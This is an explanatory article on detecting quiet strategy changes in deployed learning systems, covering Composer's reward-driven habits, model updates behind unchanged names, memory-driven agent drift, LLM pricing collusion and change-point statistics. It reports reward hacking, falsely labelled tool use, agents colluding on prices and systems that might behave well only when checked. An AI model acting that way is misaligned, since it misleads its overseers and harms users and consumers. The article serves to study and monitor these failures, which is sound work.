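# Detecting when a deployed learning system has quietly adopted a new strategy

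## How a deployed system comes to act differently without anyone deciding it

Many AI systems keep changing after release. A developer may keep training a model on its users' reactions, or replace it with a newer one under the same name. An agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps, may store notes on finished tasks and consult them during later ones. Most such changes are improvements or do no harm. Occasionally, however, a system starts doing its job in a different way that nobody chose, while the figures on its operator's dashboard look as good as before. Methods for detecting this come from statistics, software testing, research on the internals of neural networks, and the procedures trading firms and recommender-system teams use to approve changes to their algorithms.

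### Composer, March 2026

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published an account of such a change on 26 March 2026. Its coding model, Composer, reads and edits a programmer's files, runs commands and answers questions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer on live use with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

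Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version of Composer. Cursor turns the users' reactions into reward, uses it to adjust all the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), and tests the adjusted model. If the tests find no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so a programmer can use several versions of Composer in one day.

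Composer picked up two habits this way that Cursor did not want. One involved tool calls, the structured requests by which the model asks the editor to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, which resembles ordinary data cleaning. *ClawGym II* (2026) describes a similar step, in which a training pipeline drops the dead branches left when an agent's software regenerates a malformed call. Because Cursor discarded these examples, Composer never received a negative reward for an invalid call, and it learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

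To see why, suppose success earns a reward of +1 and failure −1, and training uses the simplest policy-gradient rule, which adjusts the weights to make each output more likely in proportion to its reward. Leaving an example out of training then has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. If Composer succeeds on a task one time in five, a real attempt averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so a broken call, which is left out and counts as 0, scores higher. If it succeeds four times in five, a real attempt averages +0.6 and scores higher than a broken call. Training therefore favours broken calls only on the hard tasks. (Practical methods usually subtract a baseline from the reward first, which moves the break-even point.) Cursor's remedy was to count broken calls as negative examples. In this example they would then score −1, so a real attempt would be better on any task Composer has some chance of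 solving.

A rising count of broken calls would not have been enough to diagnose Composer's habit. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B, often collapsed into making large numbers of malformed calls after about 40 training steps, in a set-up that returned the error message to the model and let it continue. The paper treats this as training instability. Composer's habit differs because its broken calls came on tasks where it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the habit.

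Cursor does explain how it noticed the other habit. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and a reply that only asks a question contains no edit to penalise, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, however many questions the model asked. Left alone, the editing rate falls "precipitously", according to the post. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilise the rate. The habit was visible in the editing rate, but it would not have been noticeable in any single conversation, because a careful colleague would also ask before making a risky edit.

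Jackson and colleagues are optimistic. They argue that a model that cheats in simulated training simply gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do are less forgiving, so every attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This seems right only to the extent that users' annoyance affects the reward. It didn't for either of Composer's habits. The filter removed the broken call before anyone could score it, and the edit-based reward had nothing to score when Composer asked a question. In the case of the questions, at least, people found the problem by watching a metric other than the reward.

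### Policy, strategy and carried state

A *policy* is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which a system chooses an action given what it has seen. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) defines it as π: S → Δ(A), a map from the agent's state (its compressed summary of everything so far) to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, it helps to separate the inputs and write π(a | x, c, θ), the probability of action a given the present request x, the *carried state* c and the weights θ. Carried state is everything besides the weights that shapes behaviour, such as the conversation so far, stored memory, records shared with other agents, and the system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation). When Composer decides whether to edit a file, c includes the user's earlier messages and information about recently used files.

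A *strategy* is coarser than a policy. It is a pattern of choices across many situations that explains how the system gets its reward or completes its task, such as asking a question when an edit looks risky. Nearly every five-hour update changed Composer's policy, in that some probabilities moved, but few can have changed its strategy. An alarm that went off at every policy change would therefore be useless to Cursor.

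*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measured reward in a way the designers did not want. Both of Composer's habits qualify, although the questions are a less clear example because the designers wanted some questions, just fewer. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, and each Composer cycle produces one. An operator who keeps old checkpoints can search them to find when the editing rate began to drop. The *reference version* is the frozen, approved copy that an operator compares with the current system.

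### Four routes

Composer's weights, θ, changed because Cursor kept training it on live feedback. Few companies are known to do this, but some do it on a large scale. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor's code-completion system, Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day and takes an hour and a half to two hours to complete a cycle of deployment and data collection. They also describe Lyft, which in 2021 deployed an algorithm for matching drivers to riders that keeps updating its value estimates from the outcomes of its own matches. Lyft's engineers remarked that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive live experiments that switched between policies before the global launch.

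On this route the operator can see nearly everything, since it holds the training data, the reward logs and any checkpoints it has saved. Users can at most notice that today's version differs from yesterday's. Behdin and colleagues, who argue that such systems should never stop learning, advise engineers to treat checkpoints "as evolving rather than versioned artifacts". They also recommend continual monitoring and a fallback policy. But an operator who took the advice about checkpoints literally would have no earlier checkpoints to examine when a measured rate started to fall.

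A second route is an update by the provider behind an unchanged name, and here the customer who built a product on the model is the one in the dark. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company introduced a model name, "chat-latest", on 28 May 2026 and replaced the model behind it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. Each replacement got a short dated notice with a recommendation to use other models in production. The notices do not describe how the new model behaves differently. (OpenAI's update of GPT-4o in April 2025, which made that model flatter its users, also arrived under the old name.)

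Customers can often avoid this by asking for a fixed version, but that fixes only part of the system. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights and configuration behind a given model ID never change, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can. Anthropic expects the resulting differences in behaviour to be minor, but they may not always be. For example, on 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in two models it had released three days before, without changing their names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

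Even the provider may struggle to see how its own changes have affected a system. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning and told users so in the product. On 26 March a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn in sessions that had once sat idle for an hour, so the agent kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. On 16 April a new line in the system prompt capped the text between tool calls at 25 words. None of these changes altered the model's weights. Because they affected different groups of users on different schedules, their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. Its internal tests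 did not initially reproduce the problems. The word limit had passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop. All three faults were in the products built around the model and did not affect the API, the direct programming interface, so a customer testing the model through the API would have found nothing wrong.

The third route is memory, which can change how a system acts even if its weights never change. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) studies agents that carry their state in the harness, the software wrapped around the model. In ReasoningBank, a memory system that *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines, the agent evaluates its own performance after each task, adds selected experiences to a memory bank, and retrieves material from it for later tasks. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026)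 points out that a stored record has an effect only when the agent reuses it.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent that offers refunds to people who have not asked for one. The paper classes this as reward hacking during deployment, which fits because a refund tends to please customers whether or not the shop owes it. Specific incidents in the agent's experience could trigger the shift abruptly, whereas safety declined cumulatively in the agents whose weights changed. Monitoring that assumes gradual change may therefore miss it.

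The company that trained the underlying model is unlikely to see any of this, because the weights have not changed since release. The agent's operator can read its memory, which is a better record than the weights can provide. That record lasts only if someone keeps copies, because some systems rewrite or delete their own entries as they go. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes one such system, Dynamic Cheatsheet.

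The shortest-lived changes happen within a single conversation or a team of agents. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games, in a version with a hidden solution they could exploit. Two of the five models never exploited it. The other three, each run through 20 series, often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found the exploit. Once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. The same weights therefore produced different strategies early and late in a series. *COBALT* (2026) studies a related effect, in-context reward hacking, in programming tasks where some test cases are wrong. Models revise their code to satisfy the faulty feedback and drift away from their trained behaviour without any parameter updates.

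When a model's behaviour changes during a conversation, anyone with the transcript can see what happened, but a developer who tests the same model in an empty conversation will find the old behaviour. When agents work as a team, the evidence is split across several logs, which matters because cheating can spread from one agent to another. Some teams of agents also save lessons from their joint work to a shared memory, and a change saved there persists after the conversation ends.

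### What makes a change quiet

On all four routes, a change can be quiet because nobody made a decision that could be announced. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing use of goblins and gremlins in its models' metaphors. After GPT-5.1's release, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often, and no failing test or odd training metric had pointed to the change. It was found after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, when a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their check. The cause was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. This reward scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the goblins, but the habit also grew in training samples without the Nerdy prompt. Although this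 was a verbal tic rather than a strategy, a more consequential behavior could also be shaped by a reward that nobody knew they were giving, or spread beyond the setting that the reward applied to.

A change in strategy is more troublesome when headline metrics hold steady or improve. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small language model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but an automatic checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so copying it earned full reward. Over 20 rounds of training, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell, so anyone watching only the reward would have seen steady progress. The model had already seen the trick in its initial training examples, so the experiment shows how training amplifies a hack but offers little evidence of how a model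 would discover one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports the same divergence in clinical counselling and creative writing, where the reward model's score kept climbing while results on outside benchmarks eventually declined.

An improved metric can be hard to interpret, as Cursor's published figures show. In live comparisons, Cursor's training raised the persistence of Composer's edits in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. A model could raise the first figure by leaving out risky edits, without writing better code. Jackson and colleagues do not connect these gains with the clarifying questions, and the model may have improved, but the metric would look much the same either way. For Cursor Tab, Behdin and colleagues report 21% fewer suggestions shown and a 28% higher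 acceptance rate, and they count both the drop and the rise as benefits of continual learning.

None of this requires the system to hide anything. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "deliberately" emitted broken calls, but the same behavior can arise without intention whenever one output has a higher expected reward than another, as in the arithmetic above. A less clear case is "calculator hacking", which OpenAI found in GPT-5.1. The model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes this as reward hacking. The model labeled the action falsely, but if the label happened to earn reward, it is not by itself evidence that the model wanted to deceive.

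Deliberate concealment is a separate and harder problem. A system that meant to hide a new strategy could keep to its old behaviour wherever it expected a check, so an unchanged test result would not be reassuring. OpenAI acknowledges that it relies on reading the model's written reasoning to detect some behaviours, and that it might miss them if future models learned to obscure their intent. By contrast, anyone who plotted Composer's edit rate could see it drop, because nothing in its training had rewarded keeping the rate up.

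## Telling a new strategy from new inputs, new skill or chance

When Composer's editing rate fell, Cursor blamed its reward function. Such a rate can also fall because programmers start sending riskier requests, because the model gets better or worse at some kind of edit, or because the figures are noisy. An operator has to rule these out before concluding that the system has a new strategy.

### What an action rate mixes together

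Let s be the kind of situation a system meets and a an action it can take. The overall rate of the action is

P(a) = Σₛ P(s) π(a | s)

The overall rate of an action, P(a), is the sum, over every kind of situation, of how often that situation comes up multiplied by how often the policy π chooses the action in it. A dashboard usually shows only P(a). A change of strategy is a change in π, but P(a) can also change because the mix of situations has changed, and it can stay the same even when π changes.

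Take an invented coding assistant that gets two kinds of request, routine and risky, and either edits the code or asks a question.

| | Risky share of requests | Edits when routine | Edits when risky | Overall editing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 20% | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Same policy, riskier requests | 50% | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| New policy, same requests | 20% | 95% | 20% | 80% |
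| Another new policy, same requests | 20% | 100% | 40% | 88% |

In the second row, the editing rate drops by more than ten points although the policy is the same. In the last row, the assistant has stopped asking about routine requests and now asks about most of the risky ones, but the overall rate is unchanged.

One remedy is to compute the rate separately for each kind of request, but this works only as well as the requests are sorted. If the requests labelled "risky" become riskier, the editing rate within that group will fall even if the policy hasn't changed. Agents that work over many steps are harder to assess, because their early actions affect which situations they meet later.

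A change in the environment can alter a system's behavior even when its policy stays the same. Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, treat each run of a reinforcement-learning agent as a string of states and count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an old string into a recent one. These distances distinguished changed environments from unchanged ones. Lee and Shim could attribute a larger distance to the environment because they held the policy fixed. An operator whose system is still training can't do that, because the policy may have changed too.

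Chance is easier to deal with. With 1,000 independent requests before an update and 1,000 after it, a fall from 88% to 80% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a real change is much more likely than chance. With 100 requests each, the standard error is about 5 points, and the same fall could well be chance. Requests from the same user tend to be similar, so the true standard error is usually larger than these figures.

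### Putting the same requests to both versions

An operator can take the mix of requests out of the question by giving both versions the same ones. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure of disagreement between consecutive versions:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering, abstaining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. In practice, D is the share of a fixed test set on which the two versions produce different types of outcome. An update may improve outcomes, so a value above zero isn't necessarily bad. Staff can use the comparison to identify which requests to inspect.

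D can pick up changes that cancel out in the overall rate, but single runs can mislead when outcomes are partly random. In the last row of the table, the old and new assistants disagree on 14.4% of requests if the operator runs each request once per version. Two runs of the old assistant disagree on 17.2%, so the 14.4% alone isn't evidence of a change. The new assistant agrees with the old one more often than the old one agrees with itself because it is so consistent on routine requests. The operator can solve this by running every request many times and comparing the most common outcomes. The old assistant then never disagrees with itself, and the two assistants disagree on all the risky requests, which make up 20% of the total.

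The alarm threshold needs similar care. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated a financial institution's inventory of 17 agents and monitored the agents' written reasoning for drift. When they set the threshold by the common method of comparing two halves of the baseline sample, it flagged roughly 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk tier. A mismatch in sample sizes caused these false alarms, which disappeared when they calibrated the threshold on the same statistic as the live test.

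Even a well-calibrated D misses a change when the system reaches the same type of outcome for different reasons. Suppose the assistant used to ask questions when a request was ambiguous and now asks when an edit looks risky. On requests that are both ambiguous and risky, it asks either way. Abbas and colleagues recommend also scoring the content of answers for correctness, but the question might be sensible under both strategies. Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that an agent's outputs can stay stable while its reasoning shifts to a new justification, so they monitor the reasoning. Monitoring it helps only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what produces the action.

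### Old and new version, old and new inputs

Abbas and colleagues advise testing each update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set from changed conditions. If the operator also runs the reference version on both, it gets a four-way comparison. Suppose the assistant's new version edits only 20% of risky requests, and the risky share has meanwhile risen to 50%:

| Editing rate | Old inputs | New inputs |
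|---|---|---|
| Old version | 88% | 77.5% |
| New version | 80% | 57.5% |

The live rate has fallen 30.5 points, from 88% to 57.5%. The change in inputs alone accounts for 10.5 points, which is how much the old version loses on the new inputs. The policy change alone accounts for another 8, the gap between the two versions on the old inputs. The remaining 12 points come from the combination, because the new behavior applies to risky requests and there are now more of them.

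The inputs would have explained the whole fall if the two versions had matched on both sets, and the policy would have explained it if each version had scored the same on old and new inputs but the versions had differed from each other. The versions can also agree on the old inputs and differ on the new ones. The update has then changed the policy in situations that the old set lacks or under-represents, and an operator who reruns only the old tests will not notice. For example, the policy in the last row of the first table and the reference version both edit 88% of the time on the old mix, but when half the requests are risky, the policy edits 70% of the time and the reference version 77.5%.

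To make this comparison, the operator must still be able to run the old version with its old carried state. Logged conversations are hard to replay because the user's second message was a reply to what the system did at the time. The operator can compare only the first decision in each conversation, or can simulate the user, which adds another source of error. The new version may also have changed the inputs, for example if users got tired of being asked questions and began to write longer requests.

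A clear policy effect can still result from a change in skill. In the simplified arithmetic for Composer's broken calls, a real attempt scores better than a broken call only if it succeeds more than half the time. A model whose success rate on some class of tasks rises from 40% to 60% should therefore stop making broken calls on that class. Its policy has changed, but it still follows the same strategy of breaking the call when failure is likely. To check for this, the operator can make both versions attempt every task, measure how often each succeeds, and then compare what they do when free to choose on tasks where their success rates are equal. If their choices match, skill probably explains the difference.

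### When the logs cannot separate two strategies

Two strategies can agree in every situation that occurs. For example, two shops may both charge a high price month after month. The first shop's rule may be to always charge that price, or to charge it until the second shop cuts its price and then cut too. While neither shop cuts its price, the two rules produce identical records, however long the records are. To find out which rule the first shop follows, the second shop has to cut its price and see whether the first does the same.

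*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two firms that each set prices using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each firm's algorithm kept a table of estimated long-run profits, with one entry for each price in each state. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so 15 possible prices gave 225 states and 3,375 entries. After each period, the algorithm moved the entry it had just used part of the way towards the profit it had earned plus the discounted value of the best entry in the next state. It chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude.

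Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until both algorithms' preferred price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. The average profit was 0.85 on a scale where 0 is the profit of ordinary one-shot competition and 1 is the profit of a monopoly.

High profits alone do not show why neither firm undercuts the other. To find out, the researchers forced one trained algorithm to cut its price for a single period to the level that maximised its immediate profit, then let both algorithms continue with their learned policies. In the next period the rival cut its price too, by about 13%, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The original cut was unprofitable for the firm that made it in more than 95% of cases. A rule of always charging the same high price could not have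 produced this response. When the researchers made the algorithms short-sighted, so that future losses counted for little, the profit measure fell as low as 0.16, which also suggests that the response to price cuts helps keep prices high.

Calvano and colleagues conclude that the algorithms had learned to punish defection. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and got the same pattern, with the rival's price falling in 1,013 of them. Then they forced one firm to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival also cut its price after this friendly move, and prices returned as before. In 914 pairs all 225 states led back to the same long-run prices, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had similarly found that prices returned from every possible state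 in 92% of sessions, but had interpreted this as a sign that cooperation was robust.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also computed the most profitable plan against each rival's frozen policy. Following that plan raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average (10.4% in five pairs trained under the original stopping rule). The rival's response therefore deters a one-period price cut, but not a better-planned deviation that the algorithms never tried.

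I find the audit persuasive on its main point, that a price drop and return are not enough to establish a punishment strategy. The response to a price rise isn't enough to decide the question either, because, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso grant, a rule meant to deter may legitimately react to any departure from the steady price. The forced price cut showed that each algorithm reacts to its rival's price, which no record of steady prices could show. But it took further interventions to work out the purpose of that reaction, and stopping after the cut could easily have led to overconfidence.

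Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave old policies new inputs by switching off learning and pairing pricing algorithms from separate training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Neither policy had changed, but someone watching only the prices might have thought that the firms had abandoned a cooperative strategy.

### Whether such learning could happen in realistic time

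The algorithms in the 2020 study learned slowly. At the middle of the range of settings, they took about 850,000 periods to settle, or around eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that profits start to rise long before the algorithms settle, that firms could train them in simulation first, and that financial markets can produce millions of interactions within days. The benefit of simulated training is limited, because what the algorithms learn is largely specific to their partner. When the researchers re-matched trained algorithms and let them keep learning, the profit measure dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

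Sceptics also doubt that Q-learning is representative of pricing algorithms. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that it is widely used in real pricing. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested other standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller takes all the demand. Those that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle, and most settled near the competitive price.

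The objection about time largely doesn't apply to language models. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market modelled on the 2020 study and told them to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw the last 100 periods and could leave written plans for its next turn. Prices were well above the competitive level within 300 periods. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The model's weights never changed during these runs, so whatever the agents learned about their market was in the price history and their written plans.

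It is less clear how far this result applies to real markets, because it depends on who the competitors are. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient language-model agents priced 22% above the competitive level. This fell to 10% when one of the two was short-sighted and to 7% when one had less market data. These findings fit evidence from German petrol stations that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms.

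The software around the model can also affect its strategy. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents that set one price per period from the raw price history, including rivals' prices, could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and only periodically issued a probability distribution over prices moved towards competition when they faced each other. An operator who changes how an agent receives its history should therefore treat the agent as a new version, even if the model and its instructions are the same.

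### A new strategy or a new goal

A goal is the outcome that a system's strategies serve. A Q-learning algorithm's goal is the reward in its code, which stays the same until someone edits it, so the algorithm can move from low prices to high ones without changing its goal. A language model's goal is harder to identify because it depends on both the instructions and what the model learned in training. An agent that keeps prices high may be pursuing profit, as instructed, or may favour high prices for some other reason.

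To tell which goal an agent has, one needs situations where the two goals call for different actions. Keppo and colleagues created one, although they were not testing for goals, when they instructed both agents to care only about immediate profit. Prices fell to roughly the competitive level, as one would expect if high prices were a means to long-run profit. Fish and colleagues told their agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and the average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. This is weak evidence of a different goal, because the agents were not told how much to discount the future, and a fairly patient profit-seeker could follow the instruction without changing its prices.

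A system that keeps using a strategy after it stops being rewarded may have a new goal, or it may be following a rigid habit. The re-matched Q-learning algorithms had no new goal. They kept charging prices that didn't suit their new partners because they were using parts of their tables that training had barely updated. Stronger evidence of a new goal would be a system that finds different routes to the same unrequested outcome when someone blocks the first one, ideally in several unrelated settings and even when this lowers its official reward. None of the pricing experiments above found this.

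Asking the system is not a good substitute. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine language models as pricing agents and found that collusive pricing and faithful reasoning varied separately. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately, but its stated reasoning did not match the structure of its decisions. The model whose reasoning best matched its decisions also priced above the competitive level.

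Changing an agent's written plans can test whether they affect its behaviour. Fish and colleagues rewound their simulation to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. The next price was higher by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about as much, so erasing the notes cannot explain both results. The plans evidently influence the price, but they do not reveal the agent's goal, because an agent that pursues profit and one that favours high prices for their own sake could both charge more after reading a warning about price wars.

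## Watching live behaviour for a change point

Comparing two versions on the same inputs takes enough work that an operator needs a reason to start. An easier first step is to track how often a behaviour occurs in live traffic and raise an alarm when that rate shifts. In statistics, a *change point* is the moment when the process behind a stream of data changes, and *sequential change detection* means looking for one as the data arrive. A detector has a *false-alarm rate*, which is how often it fires when nothing has changed, and a *detection delay*, which is how long it takes to fire after a change.

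### Adding up the evidence

The operator first chooses something to measure in every interaction, such as whether a coding assistant edited the code (the rate that gave away Composer's habit of asking questions). Logs from the reference version show how that measure normally behaves. The operator then needs a rule for adding up evidence against normal behaviour, and a threshold at which to raise the alarm. The best-known rule is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

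W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ln[p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)])

Here x_t is the latest observation, p₀ is its probability under normal behaviour, and p₁ is its probability after the change the operator wants to detect. The logarithm of p₁/p₀, called the log-likelihood ratio, is positive when the observation is more likely after the change than before it. The alarm goes off when W_t reaches a threshold h.

Suppose an assistant edits the code in 70% of interactions, and its operator wants to know if the rate falls to 60%. Each edit adds ln(0.6/0.7), or −0.154, to W, and each interaction without an edit adds ln(0.4/0.3), or +0.288. While the rate is 70%, the average step is −0.022, so W keeps falling back to zero. At 60%, the average step is +0.023 and W climbs. Because W can't go below zero, a long stretch of normal behaviour doesn't delay the detection of a later change. The last interaction at which W stood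 at zero is a good estimate of when the change began, so the operator can use it to choose which checkpoints to examine.

If the observations are independent and p₀ correctly describes normal behaviour, the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^h interactions. This is because the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1 under normal behaviour, so evidence gathered from any given starting point has at most a 1 in e^h chance of ever reaching the threshold h. Setting h = ln(10⁶), about 13.8, then gives an average of at least a million interactions before a false alarm.

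The delay is roughly h divided by the average step after the change. That average step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.0226

Dividing 13.8 by 0.0226 gives a delay of about 610 interactions. Making false alarms ten times rarer would add only about 100 more. Small changes take much longer to detect, because D is roughly proportional to the square of the change. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% would take about 2,400 interactions.

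### A change confined to a few users

Suppose that, in the same invented example, the fall from 70% to 60% affects only 2% of users. The pooled rate drops to 69.8%, and a CUSUM tuned to that drop needs about 1.45 million interactions to detect it. A CUSUM still tuned to 60% would be useless, because its average step stays at about −0.021 and W keeps returning to zero, as it did before the drop.

A service with hundreds of millions of requests a day receives 1.45 million in minutes, but the pooled rate is still a poor signal. A drop of 0.2 percentage points is hard to distinguish from the effect of ordinary changes in what users ask for. If the assistant edits 95% of routine requests and 60% of risky ones, a rise of 0.6 points in the share of risky requests produces the same drop. That share could well differ by more between weekdays and weekends. More data would only increase confidence that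 the rate had changed, without identifying the cause.

The operator can detect the change much sooner by splitting users into 50 equal groups and running a CUSUM on each. Suppose one group contains exactly the affected users. Raising h by ln 50, to about 17.7, more than allows for running 50 detectors, since each one processes only a fiftieth of the traffic. The alarm then comes after about 785 interactions in the affected group, or some 39,000 overall, about 1/37 of the wait with the pooled rate.

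This gain depends entirely on the grouping. If the affected users are spread evenly over the 50 groups, every group's rate falls to 69.8% and the operator gains nothing. Language, account type and kind of task are obvious ways to split users, but a model that has learned to manipulate a small group of users may have picked them out by something in their messages that no database field records. A steady pooled metric is good evidence that the typical user gets the same treatment as before, but very weak evidence about any small group.

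Setting p₀ is a further problem for a system that keeps training, because its normal behaviour is supposed to change. If the operator re-estimates p₀ after every update, a slow decline never triggers an alarm. At five updates a day and a fall of 0.1 percentage points per update, the editing rate would drop from 70% to 60% in 20 days without any version differing noticeably from the one before. Keeping p₀ tied to the reference version avoids this, but also causes alarms for improvements that the developers intended. Those alarms at least make someone look at the change and decide whether to approve a new reference version.

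### When interactions are not independent

The e^h guarantee also assumes that each interaction is a fresh piece of evidence. To take an extreme case, suppose users arrive one at a time and make ten requests each, and each user gets either ten edits or none. CUSUM would count one piece of evidence ten times, and the guaranteed time between false alarms would shrink from a million interactions to a few dozen. (The real average would be longer than the guarantee, but nowhere near a million.)

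*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes treating a language model's log as a single dependent process. Each record holds the prompt, the response and any feedback, and each prompt may depend on everything before it. The operator reduces each record to a score, such as whether the model refused or a person had to correct it, and looks for a change in the score's distribution *given the past*. For the coding assistant, p₀ would be the probability of an edit given the conversation so far, rather than a fixed 70%.

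This is the right target, but those conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, and Xie's article proposes the approach without reporting any experiments. After an alarm, the operator still has to find the cause, which may be in the retrieval system or the tools rather than the model. Xie lists possible responses ranging from recalibration and human review to suspending a single feature.

The problem is easier when a system repeats a task in a fixed format. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, designed a test for agents that run through the same kind of episode again and again. Rewards within an episode can depend on each other in any way, as long as the episodes themselves are independent. The test treats the T rewards of an episode as one list, X, and uses recorded reference episodes to estimate the covariance matrix Σ,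 which describes how much each step's reward varies and which steps vary together. Rather than averaging the rewards, it computes

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

where 1 is a list of ones. This weighted sum gives little weight to steps at which the reward is normally erratic. For example, if an episode has two independent steps whose rewards have variances of 1 and 100, an equal drop at both steps stands out about five times as clearly in the weighted sum as in the simple average. Greenberg and Mannor prove that no other test is better at detecting a uniform drop if the rewards are normally distributed. Without that assumption, theirs is still at least as good as the simple average when the run of data is long.

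To control false alarms, they draw whole episodes at random from the reference data, string them together into simulated runs, and apply the test at every point where it would run live. They choose the threshold so that only 5% of the simulated runs trigger an alarm. Drawing whole episodes preserves the dependence between observations within each episode.

The new tests were tried on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-dimensional cheetah run and making a humanoid walk. The false-alarm rate was close to 5%. When the penalty for movement was increased, the new tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes. On the pendulum, a test of the simple average detected nothing even when the penalty was tripled. The pendulum is a favourable case because the variance of its reward differs between steps by up to five orders of magnitude. The weighting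 would help less in a system with more even noise. It can also hide a change. Lengthening the pendulum's pole lowered some rewards but slightly raised the heavily weighted ones, so the weighted sum missed the change. Running the new test alongside standard ones gave reasonable results in every scenario.

In these experiments the policy was frozen and the environment changed, whereas in a quiet change of strategy, the policy changes while the environment stays the same. Greenberg and Mannor note that their method works on any signal that comes in episodes, so an operator could apply it to a record of actions. But conversations have no fixed length, and the fifth turn of one has little in common with the fifth turn of another, so the method would suit an invoice-processing agent better than a general chatbot.

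Reward is an even less reliable signal when the agents are still learning. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents on a task in which one sees the colour of the goal and sends a message, and the other uses the message to find the right landmark. After 20,000 episodes the researchers changed which landmark earned the reward. They then compared three detectors over three training runs:

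| What the detector monitors | Runs in which it caught the change | Average delay, in episodes | Average alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward per episode | 1 of 3 | 18,424 | 0 |
| Eight-episode moving average of reward | 3 of 3 | 104 | 298 |
| Variability of that moving average | 3 of 3 | 251 | 11 |

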